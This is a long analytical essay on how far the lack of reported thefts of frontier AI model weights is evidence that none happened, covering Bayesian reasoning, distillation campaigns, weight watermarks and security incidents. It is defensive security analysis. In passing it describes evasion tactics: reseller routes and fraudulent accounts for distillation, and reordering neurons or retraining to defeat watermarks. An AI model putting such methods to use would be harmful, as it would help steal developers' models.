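Priors do differ this much. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who has worked as a researcher at both companies, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies had already infiltrated them. A spy on the staff hasn't necessarily copied any weights, so his figure isn't a prior for theft, but someone who accepted it might well start with a high one. If d is 0.1, the lack of reported thefts should barely change that person's belief or the belief of a sceptic who starts at 5%. They would do better to discuss why their priors differ than to argue about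 the lack of reports.

The formula is simpler when written in odds. The absence of a known theft multiplies the odds that one occurred by 1 − d, whatever the odds were before. The odds fall by 10% if d is 0.1 and by 90% if d is 0.9.

Most people who estimate the chance of a theft already know that nobody has reported one, and their estimate probably takes this into account. If they then use that estimate as the prior in the formula, they can easily count the lack of reports twice. The prior has to be what they would have believed on other grounds, such as the value of the weights and the skill of the likely thieves.

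The absence of known thefts is also stronger evidence against many thefts than against one. If d is 0.1 and thefts come to light independently, the chance of hearing about none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, for ten thefts and 4% for 30.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

If a piece of evidence is more likely when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, then looking for it without finding it makes the hypothesis less likely. Someone who looks at the snow around a cabin and sees no bear tracks has a reason to think that no bear has visited. Some people still dismiss the absence of known theft entirely, on the ground that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", a motto that Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, used in 2002 about the UN inspectors' failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent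 Evidence Reasoning*, argued that the motto is false under quite ordinary conditions.

Two of Stephens's conditions are hard to meet for stolen weights. The first is that somebody must have looked, since a person who never checks the snow sees no tracks whether or not a bear has come. The public can read the news, but only developers can search their own logs, and only until those logs expire.

People must also take into account everything they know. Stephens imagines sharing the cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks. Clean snow is then equally likely with or without a bear, so it isn't evidence either way. A covert thief also tries to hide the evidence, but even good spies sometimes leave some, so d is low but not zero.

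Stephens's argument shows that a belief should change, but not by how much. An essay on the website Read the Sequences adds that the size of the change depends on how likely the cause is to produce the observation. Fossils form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record is very weak evidence that a species never existed. For thefts of weights, d corresponds to the chance that an animal leaves a fossil.

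On a stricter view, which Brewer calls the Probabilistic View in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, absence counts as evidence when people strongly expected to find something. Brewer objects that scientists who study the distant past rely on absence even though they seldom expect to find much. He thinks they are right to do so because it gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. Someone could likewise treat "no theft has happened" as a working assumption, then check what it depends on, such as how long each laboratory keeps its logs. This is a sensible plan for research, but until someone has done the checking, d still limits how strongly the absence of known theft supports the claim that none has happened.

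A developer's own silence is a separate matter. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* explains why people often treat a failure to deny something as an admission. In the paper's Bayesian model, a source wants its audience to believe a claim but also has to be accurate. If the source says nothing, it probably doesn't believe the claim.

Suppose a developer that knows of no theft would say so 60% of the time when asked, while a developer that is hiding one would falsely deny it 10% of the time. If the chance of a hidden theft starts at 5%, it rises to about 11% if the developer says nothing and falls to about 1% if it denies a theft. Silence is not evidence when a company never comments on security, because it would be silent in either case. A denial is also no evidence against a theft that the developer hasn't noticed.

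### An upper bound on the rate of theft

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of theft without a prior, which Bayes' rule requires and people disagree about. The limit is the rate above which the absence of known thefts would be surprising. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If none of n patients has had the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication therefore can't exclude a risk of 3%.

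For thefts, the unit of exposure is the lab-year, one laboratory observed for one year. If thefts happen independently at a constant rate of λ per lab-year, the chance of no theft in E lab-years is e^(−λE). The upper bound on λ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−λE) = 0.05 gives λE = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/E. Five laboratories observed for three years make 15 lab-years. If every theft became public at once, zero known thefts would give a bound of about 3/15 = 0.2 per lab-year, or one theft per laboratory every five years.

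Eypasch and colleagues gave the rule for more than 30 patients, but this calculation uses only 15 lab-years. The limit matters because 3/n only approximates the bound for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has a complication. For 15 lab-years, the exact bound on the chance that a laboratory suffers at least one theft in a year is 18%, close to the 20% that 3/n gives.

The share d of thefts that becomes public matters far more. Known thefts occur at a rate of λd, so the bound on the true rate becomes 3/(dE).

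| d | Upper bound per lab-year | Thefts in 15 lab-years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 60 |

If d is 0.1, thieves could have been taking weights from these five laboratories at a rate of 30 thefts in three years, and there would still be a 5% chance of hearing nothing. This bound is the highest rate that the absence of known thefts can't exclude by itself, not an estimate of how many thefts occurred. Hardly anyone believes the rate has been that high, and there may be other good reasons to think it is much lower.

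*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds exaggerates the risk. Suppose an analyst treats each of the five laboratories separately, with d equal to 1. Each has three lab-years of exposure, so its bound is one theft a year, and the five bounds add up to five a year. The pooled calculation gives 0.2 × 5, or one a year. If all five laboratories were at their separate bounds, the chance of no theft at any of them in three years would be about one in three million. Similarly, if a cautious analyst calculates d by multiplying low figures for detection, confirmation and disclosure, the product may be lower than the analyst would think plausible.

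The count of zero thefts also depends on which incidents are included. Intruders reached unfinished weights at Fireworks and took finished ones from NovelAI, but neither company developed a leading closed model. An analyst who includes such cases must also include the years in which hundreds of similar companies lost nothing. Adding one theft without adding those years would raise the bound for d = 1 from 0.2 to 0.32.

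The opposite mistake is to leave out a bad period. A reader of Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) asked whether, if a book had an error on the first page and none on the next 300, he could treat those 300 pages as a separate sample. Leaving out the first page discards evidence, unless there is reason to think the later pages are different, such as a new proofreader. An analyst could start counting when a laboratory rebuilt its security, but shouldn't start just after a theft merely because no other theft is known since then.

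### Thefts that are not public yet

So far the calculation has assumed that a theft becomes public immediately or never. But a newspaper reported the intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum more than a year after it happened, and some thefts could likewise have happened already but not yet become public.

Suppose that thefts happened at an even rate over the past three years, that all of them eventually become public, and that the delay before disclosure is exponentially distributed with an average of two years. The chance that a theft from t years ago is already public is then 1 − e^(−t/2). Averaged over the three years, this comes to 1 − (2/3)(1 − e^(−1.5)), or about 48%, so more than half the thefts would still be secret.

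The share of thefts that would be public by now is 71% for the oldest of the three years, 52% for the middle year and 21% for the latest. The absence of known theft is therefore weakest as evidence about the newest models, which are probably the ones people most want to know about. If the number of thefts had doubled each year, only 37% of all thefts over the three years would be public by now.

The correction reduces the 15 lab-years to about 7.2 effective ones. The upper bound rises from 0.2 to 0.41 thefts per lab-year if every theft eventually becomes public, and from 2 to 4.1 if only one in ten ever does. The result depends heavily on the average delay, which is a guess. If the average were six months, 83% of the thefts would be public by now, but if it were five years, only 25% would be.

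Assuming the same two-year average delay before a theft becomes public, 96% of the thefts from these three years that will ever come out will have done so five years from now. If there is still no report by then, delay will no longer explain much of the absence, but any thefts that never come out will still be missing from the record.

### Shared campaigns and different kinds of thief

The rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability, as the textbook summary in O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. Thefts from AI laboratories may not be independent. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents between the beginning of October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In several cases the intruders sought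 keys for using hosted models, not weights. Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to attribute all the incidents to one group, but 14 incidents in about five weeks do not look independent.

In the extreme case, every campaign hits all five laboratories, so three years of observation amount to three independent units, not 15. If d is 1, the bound is one campaign a year, so each laboratory could be losing its weights once a year, five times the rate in the original calculation. However, a campaign with five victims has five chances of exposure. If each victim has a 10% chance of making the theft public, the chance that at least one does is 41%, and the bound is 2.4 campaigns a year. That is not much higher than the bound of two thefts per lab-year for independent thefts with the same d. Clustering therefore changes the bound little when most thefts stay secret, provided that the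 victims have separate chances of exposing the campaign.

A more serious problem is that d differs between kinds of thief. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the intruders belonged to a well-known criminal group that was after money. The public heard about them within weeks. A state's top-priority operation would presumably be much harder to notice.

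Suppose that the 30% prior consists of 15% for a theft by criminals, with a d of 0.8, and 15% for a theft by a state, with a d of 0.05, and that at most one theft has happened. After silence, the chance of a criminal theft falls to about 3%, while the chance of a state theft rises slightly, to about 16%, because criminal theft has become much less likely. If a theft has happened, the odds that a state did it rise from even to almost five to one. An analyst who used a single average d of 0.425 would also get a total of about 20%, but wouldn't see that almost all of the reassurance concerns criminals.

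### When silence would be strong evidence

For the absence of known theft to lower a 30% belief that weights have been stolen to 5%, d, the chance that a theft would be publicly known, has to be about 0.88. If detection, confirmation and disclosure are equally likely, each needs a chance of about 96%. A developer might get close to that for detection and confirmation if it recorded every access to the weights, kept the records for years and let outsiders check them. Disclosure would probably have to be required by law, whether or not anyone had been injured. Enough time would also have to pass for the slower cases to become public.

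The absence of reports is strong evidence that no public leak has happened. If somebody posts the weights of a leading closed model online and other people can run them, the news spreads within days, so d is close to 1. With a d of 0.99, the absence of reports lowers a 30% belief in such a leak to 0.4%.

Stephens also mentions the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which Holmes concludes from a dog's silence that the culprit was someone it knew, because it would have barked at a stranger. The silence is strong evidence against a stranger, but it doesn't clear the people who live in the house. Similarly, if a laboratory had excellent alarms against outsiders, the lack of an alarm would be good evidence that no outsider had taken the weights, but much weaker evidence about employees whose work involves copying them.

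### Few attempts or strong defences?

Even if the absence of reports proved that nobody had stolen any weights, we couldn't tell from it whether security was good or attempts were rare. The rate of theft λ is the number of serious attempts per lab-year multiplied by the chance p that an attempt succeeds. A laboratory that faces ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, has a rate of 0.1. So does a laboratory that faces one attempt every ten years that is certain to succeed. Their records would be equally clean. But if a state made ten attempts on each laboratory next year, the first would have about a 90% chance of keeping its weights, and the second would be certain to lose them.

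The public evidence about OpenAI is consistent with several explanations for the absence of known theft. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a company spokesperson called OpenAI one of the most targeted organisations in the world. Five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that some employees had considered the company's controls so lax that foreign governments could get sensitive information about its technology fairly easily. If both statements are accurate and apply to the weights, one would expect successful thefts, and a low d would best explain why none are publicly known. But a company has reason to stress how often it is attacked, and "targeted" could refer mostly to criminals sending fraudulent emails. The employees' example concerned technical details that anyone with access to the code could see, and the weights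 may have better protection.

To learn about p, an analyst needs a count of failed attempts. If a laboratory could show that 60 serious attempts by OC4 attackers had all failed, the rule of three would put p for that class at no more than 3/60, or 5%. The same 60 failures would prove very little about p for OC5 attackers.

The count also has to include attempts that nobody noticed at the time, and such figures are most likely to mislead when it doesn't. Suppose that states make 100 attempts, that the laboratory notices and stops 60, and that 10 of the other 40 succeed without anyone noticing. The laboratory would honestly report 60 attempts and no thefts, which gives an upper bound of 5% on the success rate, while the true rate is 10%. The laboratory can reduce this problem by hiring testers to attack it and record every attempt, including those its staff miss. The result applies to real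 spies only as far as the testers match them in skill and patience.

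## Indirect signs that weights have or have not been stolen

Even if a laboratory's staff never notice a theft, a thief who uses the stolen model may leave traces outside the lab. A foreign company might stop paying for access to a model once it has a copy, its own models might suddenly improve, or someone might recognise the stolen weights in a published file. American intelligence agencies might hear of the theft from their sources abroad.

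The best-known argument that weights have not been stolen is based on distillation, which means copying a model's abilities from its answers. Chinese developers appear to run large distillation campaigns against the leading American models. They wouldn't need to if they had those models' weights, so they probably don't have them.

### The evidence for large distillation campaigns

The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation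 the "critical core" of the companies' work on AI models.

To get these answers, the companies used grey-market resellers called "transfer stations" to bypass regional restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when one was blocked. The American developers had complained of such campaigns months earlier. In February 2026 Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account, according to Lawfare, a publication about law and national security. Google reported an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries.

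Some of the advisory's dates can't be right. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. Taken literally, the passage means that DeepSeek had access to unreleased American models, which would suggest a serious breach. The agencies are much more likely to have given the wrong period or meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, since they would hardly have revealed such a breach by accident.

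In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. He said the campaigns let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. China's foreign ministry called this "slander", according to 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The ministry was answering the April memo, not the September advisory. It would probably have denied the accusation whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence. But the argument from distillation does rest on claims by American companies and agencies, which have their own interests in the dispute.

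The advisory's executive summary describes only copying through outputs and doesn't mention stolen weights. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, which summarises the tactics and countermeasures in the advisory, doesn't mention them either, though it could have left out a passing remark. The article does list "exfiltration" among the tactics. The agencies took that category from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which also uses the word for extracting information through a model's ordinary interface. The word therefore doesn't imply that anyone copied a weight file.

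Even if the document about distillation never mentioned stolen weights, that would be weak evidence about whether any had been stolen. The agencies wrote it to help companies spot suspicious customers, and a warning about spies with access to the servers would have needed different advice.

### What the campaigns show about stolen weights

The argument has some force. A company with Claude's weights could generate as many answers as its own processors allowed, without fraudulent accounts. Anthropic couldn't block it. Anthropic also couldn't subtly alter the answers, which the agencies recommend doing to suspected distillers. The company would also see the model's full step-by-step reasoning, which developers often hide from customers. The agencies list extracting this reasoning among the more advanced tactics.

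Suppose there is a 10% chance, before considering the campaigns, that a company holds a model's weights, and that the company would run a large campaign against that model 90% of the time without the weights and 30% of the time with them. Evidence of such a campaign then lowers the chance that the company holds the weights to about 4%.

A company's queries to a model are a reason to doubt that it had the model's weights, but only for the models it queried and the time when it queried them. The agencies reported that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. That is a reason to doubt that Moonshot had Fable 5's weights then, but little reason to doubt that it had an older model's weights. DeepSeek's list contains 12 models from four American developers. If DeepSeek had stolen the weights of one developer's models, it would still have had a reason to query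 the other three developers' models.

Moonshot's list also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. According to the agencies, Moonshot distilled this model even though anyone could download it. This makes sense because a developer usually wants to add abilities to its own model, even when it can download another. A company with stolen weights would probably distil them too, but on its own machines, where it wouldn't need fraudulent accounts and the American developer couldn't see it.

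A bigger problem is that the thief may not be one of these companies. A Chinese intelligence service could hold an American model and not share it, because every extra holder makes exposure more likely. The companies would then distil as they would if nobody had stolen anything. In the calculation above, the chance of a campaign would be 90% either way, so the 10% would not change. The agencies' remark that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns doesn't affect this, since a government can know what its companies are doing without telling them what its spies have.

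Evidence about the Chinese military has the same weakness. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), draws on procurement documents to report that the military is buying AI models that developers trained on American computing power or distilled from American models. If the military could freely use a stolen frontier model, it would have less need to buy distilled ones. But a secret unit with a stolen model wouldn't disclose it in a tender, and the rest of the military would still have to buy models.

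A company that possessed stolen weights would also have reasons to continue its distillation campaigns. Chinese developers publish many of their models, but if one published a lightly altered copy of Claude, people able to recognise it would soon download it. Using the stolen model only in private would be safer, and a visible distillation campaign would offer another explanation for the company's progress. There is no evidence that any company has done this.

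Distillation is also cheap. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per answer and a price of $15 per million tokens, the answers in the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted cost about $240,000. That is far below the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation, and a government could easily pay for both.

The low price could also mean that fewer people try to steal weights, since a company that can buy most of what it wants has less reason to take the risk. But distillation isn't a perfect substitute, because distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the hosted models whose answers they are trained on, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. If American developers follow the agencies' advice and make distillation harder, theft will become more attractive. The lack of known thefts while distillation was easy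 may therefore be a poor guide to how common theft will be once it is harder to distill models.

A querying campaign would be more revealing if it stopped than if it continued. If a company that had queried Claude for a year suddenly stopped but kept querying GPT and Gemini, Anthropic would have a reason to check its logs for a theft. Better blocking or a change of supplier could produce the same pattern, so it would not be proof of theft. Only the American developers have the data to look for this pattern.

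### Sudden improvements

Anyone who stole a frontier model would immediately catch up with the leaders. Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in congressional testimony by Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute. If a Chinese developer had openly used stolen weights soon after an American release, its lag would probably have shrunk to a few weeks.

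A steady average lag is some evidence against open use of stolen weights, but it can't rule out secret use. It is also compatible with the theft of a model that was already half a year old.

One case in 2026 came closer to a jump in capability. In September, an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In a November report with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee cited this as a sign that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

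Five months is less than the average of seven, but ordinary research and distillation could easily produce a small difference on one skill. The agencies had found that Z.ai distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. A stolen copy should match the original on almost everything, including its odd weaknesses, at least until the thief retrains it. A model that catches up in hacking but trails elsewhere looks more like the result of targeted training than theft.

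### The House report and its classified annex

The two committees spent seven months on their report, which examined how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the programming tool Cursor. Their questions about the models themselves concerned origin, data, training and "potential for unauthorized distillation", according to the House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The committees did not set out to investigate whether China has stolen weights.

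The chairmen wrote in the foreword that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". They explained that Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, so the phrase refers to distilled ability, not stolen weights. An earlier Select Committee report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (April 2026), was about chip smuggling and distillation, according to the committee's announcement, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026).

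Press accounts of the November report don't mention stolen weights either. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the distillation findings and the 12 recommendations, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* explains the alleged extraction of capabilities as distillation. A confirmed Chinese theft of a leading American model would have been the biggest news in the report. The chairmen wanted to alarm the public about Chinese AI, so they would surely have put such a theft in the foreword if they had known of one and been free to publish it.

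They may not have been free to publish it, since they received classified briefings and the report has a classified annex. Evidence of theft by a state would often come from an intercepted message or an agent abroad, and publishing it could reveal the source. The unclassified part of the report is therefore least informative about state theft, which is the kind that matters most here.

The classified annex is only weak evidence of a theft, though. The committees could have needed it for details of the distillation campaigns or of the Chinese military's links with Zhipu, which one of the open annexes covers. Suppose there was a 95% chance they would write a classified annex if they knew of a theft and an 80% chance if they didn't. The annex would then raise a 5% probability that they knew of a theft to just under 6%.

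The report's public findings concern distillation. It would be wrong to claim that Congress investigated weight theft and found none, because the committees were asking about something else and part of their answer is in a secret annex. Officials who have read the annex can't correct that claim in public, so the lack of a correction is not evidence that it is true.

### Recognising a stolen copy

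Comparing a suspicious model's weights with the original model's gives better evidence of whether it contains stolen weights than comparing the two models' answers. Similar answers don't settle the question, because a distilled model may share its teacher's style, recurring phrases and mistakes.

A developer can check whether another model's weights derive from its own by looking for a fingerprint or a watermark. A fingerprint is a pattern that the weights already have, such as the relative sizes of numbers in different layers. A watermark is a pattern that the developer adds on purpose, like the one Mistral's chief executive said was in Miqu. Fingerprints work even if the developer never added a watermark, but they can also match when nothing was stolen. Miqu's fingerprint should match Llama 2's, for example, because Mistral legitimately built Miqu on Llama 2.

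Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark meant to reveal when and where a thief copied the weights. The watermark is a 128-bit string that records the time and the data centre or server. They spread it across randomly chosen weights in one layer, changing each by 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights chosen.

The changes are tiny, but they add up. Suppose R weights carry a single bit and each is changed by 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights. The changes sum to R × 6σ/√R = 6σ√R, while the weights' own random values typically sum to about σ√R, so the signal is six times as strong as the noise. With a million weights, each change is only 0.6% of σ, and a thief who doesn't know which weights to add up sees nothing unusual.

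Thieves often retrain a model, for instance to remove its refusals, which could blur the mark. To reduce the damage, Brown and colleagues calculated the direction in which a batch of training text would push the weights, and placed the mark at right angles to it. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one data-centre processor. After they trained the marked model on 1.2 million tokens of instructions, fewer than 3% of the mark's raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered all 128 bits.

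The error-correcting code may be working close to its limit. It adds 64 check bits, which can repair about seven wrong bits. If the stored string has 192 bits (128 plus 64), an error rate of 3% means about six wrong bits, which is within that limit. In a full 511-bit block, the standard length for this code, the same rate would mean about 15 wrong bits, which is too many. Since the recovery was perfect, either the string was the shorter one or the error rate was well below 3%.

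The experiment also tested the watermark less severely than a real theft would. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. The rest of their paper considers thieves who drastically compress a model to smuggle it out, then repair it with further training. One repair experiment used a billion tokens, about 800 times as much training as in the watermark test, which involved no compression. They also marked only one layer and assumed that others would behave similarly.

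A thief could also reorder the neurons in a layer, and adjust the neighbouring layers to match, without changing the model's answers. The watermarked weights would then no longer be where the developer expects them. The developer could probably undo this by lining up the suspect copy with the original, but the experiment did not cover that either.

Brown and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. A chance match is not much of a worry, since a random string matches a particular 128-bit string only once in 2¹²⁸ tries, though error correction also counts near misses as matches. A court or government would still want to see the test applied to many unmarked models before accusing anyone.

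The most serious limit is that the developer needs the suspect weights to read the watermark. Anyone can download an open model and check it, so American developers could already be testing every major Chinese release. If a company only hosts its model, outsiders see only the answers. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers recovered a model's exact final layer through its hosted interface, but the watermark Brown and colleagues made was in a different layer. If an intelligence service keeps a copy on its private servers, nobody outside the service can test it unless a defector brings it out or another service steals it back.

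Watermarks work best on the copies a careful thief is least likely to release. Suppose 5% of stolen models end up in a published file, the developer checks half of those files, the mark survives in 80% of the files checked, and the developer announces half of its matches. The public would then learn of 1% of thefts through watermarks. If other routes already expose 10%, watermarks would raise d, the probability that a theft becomes public, only to about 11%.

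Identifying marks could be more useful to the developer after a copy of the weights has surfaced. If each server's copy has its own mark, the developer can tell from a recovered file which server it came from and roughly when, even if the logs from that day expired long ago.

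## Evidence from inside frontier developers

Outsiders can rarely obtain a suspect copy of a model to check for a watermark, but they can learn something about how well developers guard the original weights. The most convincing evidence would be a long series of realistic attempts to copy a leading model's weights, with an outsider checking the results. An outside review of a developer's security is weaker evidence, followed by the developer's own claim that it meets a standard, and then by a goal it has set itself. Real security failures are harder to rank because the known ones at frontier developers in recent years involved something other than weights.

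### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a handful of people were using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had offered the model to only about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their defences. The group met in a private Discord channel. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, partly because one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. They guessed the model's online location from what they knew of Anthropic's habits. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they learned Anthropic's naming conventions for its models from data that hackers stole from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI.

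The group could send prompts to Mythos and read the answers, but nobody has reported that they could copy its weights. They needed only an amateur's resources, one member's existing access and data that somebody else had stolen. The public found out because the group wanted to show off. The Next Web reported that they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They still had access when the story appeared, so Anthropic had either not noticed them or not shut them out. They reportedly asked for harmless things, such as simple websites, to avoid attention.

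The day after the story, Anthropic told CBS News that it had so far detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). This was weak reassurance, because the investigation had just begun. But the incident gives little reason to think the group came close to the weights. A vendor whose staff only rate the model's answers doesn't need a copy of them. The incident would be much more alarming if the vendor's systems had held a copy, or a password to one, but there is no public sign of either.

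David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, drew a bolder conclusion, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, "it's already been breached by China". He argued that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. This is reasonable for the hosted model. If 2,000 people each had a 0.1% chance of sharing their access, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of them shared it. But those people could only use the model, and probably far fewer can copy the file containing its weights.

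The Mercor breach may be more relevant to weights than the Mythos access that followed from it. The hackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that a different group had compromised, and allegedly took about four terabytes. If that figure is right, they took more data than a thief would need to take a frontier model. A one-terabyte model, for example, would be a quarter of that size. Mercor is in the AI industry but isn't a frontier developer, and a laboratory presumably watches its weights more closely than Mercor watched its files.

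### The source code of Claude Code

Three weeks before the Mythos story, Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, one of its main products, which lets Claude write and run software on a customer's computer. On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that the latest version contained a source map, a file that links a finished program to the code its developers wrote. Anyone could download the file from npm, a public library of software. People copied the code to GitHub within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

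*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak contained about 500,000 lines of code but no weights. Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Nobody had to break in, so the leak doesn't show how well Anthropic's defences would withstand an attacker. It shows that Anthropic could publish something it meant to keep secret and learn of the mistake from someone outside the company.

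The same mistake could hardly expose a model. Claude Code's customers download the program but not the weights, so nobody at Anthropic has a reason to store weights with the package. A one-terabyte model would also be 50,000 times as large as the code, which comes to about 20 megabytes at 40 characters a line. Another lapse a few days earlier is more relevant to weights. Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of Mythos. A wrong setting can expose a folder of weights just as easily, and Microsoft's researchers once exposed 38 terabytes by accident. Whether this could happen to Claude's weights depends on where Anthropic keeps copies and who can change the settings.

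Anthropic had also exposed Claude Code's source in a similar way in February 2025. Any changes it made afterwards did not prevent the second leak 13 months later. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, thought somebody had bypassed the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this, but the denial is not very reassuring because it implies that the code got through those checks. Paz also warned that the code might help sophisticated attackers understand Anthropic's internal systems.

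### Linwei Ding and Google

Of the three cases, only Ding's involved deliberate theft from a frontier developer. On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips, network hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models. The trade secrets the department listed don't include weights.

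Ding was an insider, so he needed access and patience but no great hacking skill. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google found the earlier uploads around the start of 2024, about 20 months after the first one, and only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company.

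Google has one of the most experienced security departments in the industry, so the fact that Ding could keep copying documents for so long is a serious warning about insiders. It is a less serious warning about weight theft, because 2,000 pages of text come to only 6 megabytes at 3,000 characters a page, and a terabyte of weights can't be pasted into a notes app. It also isn't publicly known whether Ding could access the weights of any Google model.

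The case also does not show what a foreign intelligence service could do. Prosecutors said that Ding stole the secrets for the benefit of China. As evidence, they described how he founded a Chinese company, applied to a government talent programme and intended to help two state-controlled entities. This is an ambitious employee offering his services to a state, which belongs in RAND's OC3. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. The number of convictions is a poor guide to how often such theft happens, because a conviction requires someone to notice the theft, identify the thief and catch him within reach of an American court.

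### Why know-how escapes more easily than weights

The Mythos group, the people who copied Claude Code, and Ding all obtained or used information about how a company builds, runs or names its models. RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights helps explain why such information is easier to take than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, as RAND's SL2 benchmark already requires, but know-how is spread across laptops, documents, chats and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They also count the software around a model, such as the code Anthropic leaked, as an algorithmic insight.

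At a workshop in May 2025, 20 experts helped identify 44 methods of attack, six of which were not in RAND's work on weights. The experts thought that even amateurs could use several of these methods, including exposed passwords, wrong settings, former employees and tampered software from outside suppliers. The Claude Code leak and the Mercor breach both fit this list. The experts worried most about people, including employees who unintentionally reveal information in conversation.

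A developer can reasonably protect its weights better than its know-how. In one of RAND's examples, an organisation aims for the fourth security level for weights and only the second for insights. A developer whose source code leaks may therefore still protect its weights very well. But the leak could help a thief, since knowledge of the developer's internal systems could save weeks of searching for the weights. RAND points out that real attacks usually combine several methods, and the Mythos group used one company's stolen data to find another company's model.

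Some thieves may prefer know-how to weights. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains later, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights work immediately but provide only one model. A country with strong AI laboratories has all three resources and could be spying intensively on American developers without taking any weights. The lack of known weight theft therefore isn't evidence that states aren't spying on them.

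### Targets and claims of compliance

Developers publish a good deal about their security, but much of it describes what they hope to achieve. For example, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's security goals, which include preventing the theft of its models. When Anthropic (2026) introduced the roadmap in February, it called such goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

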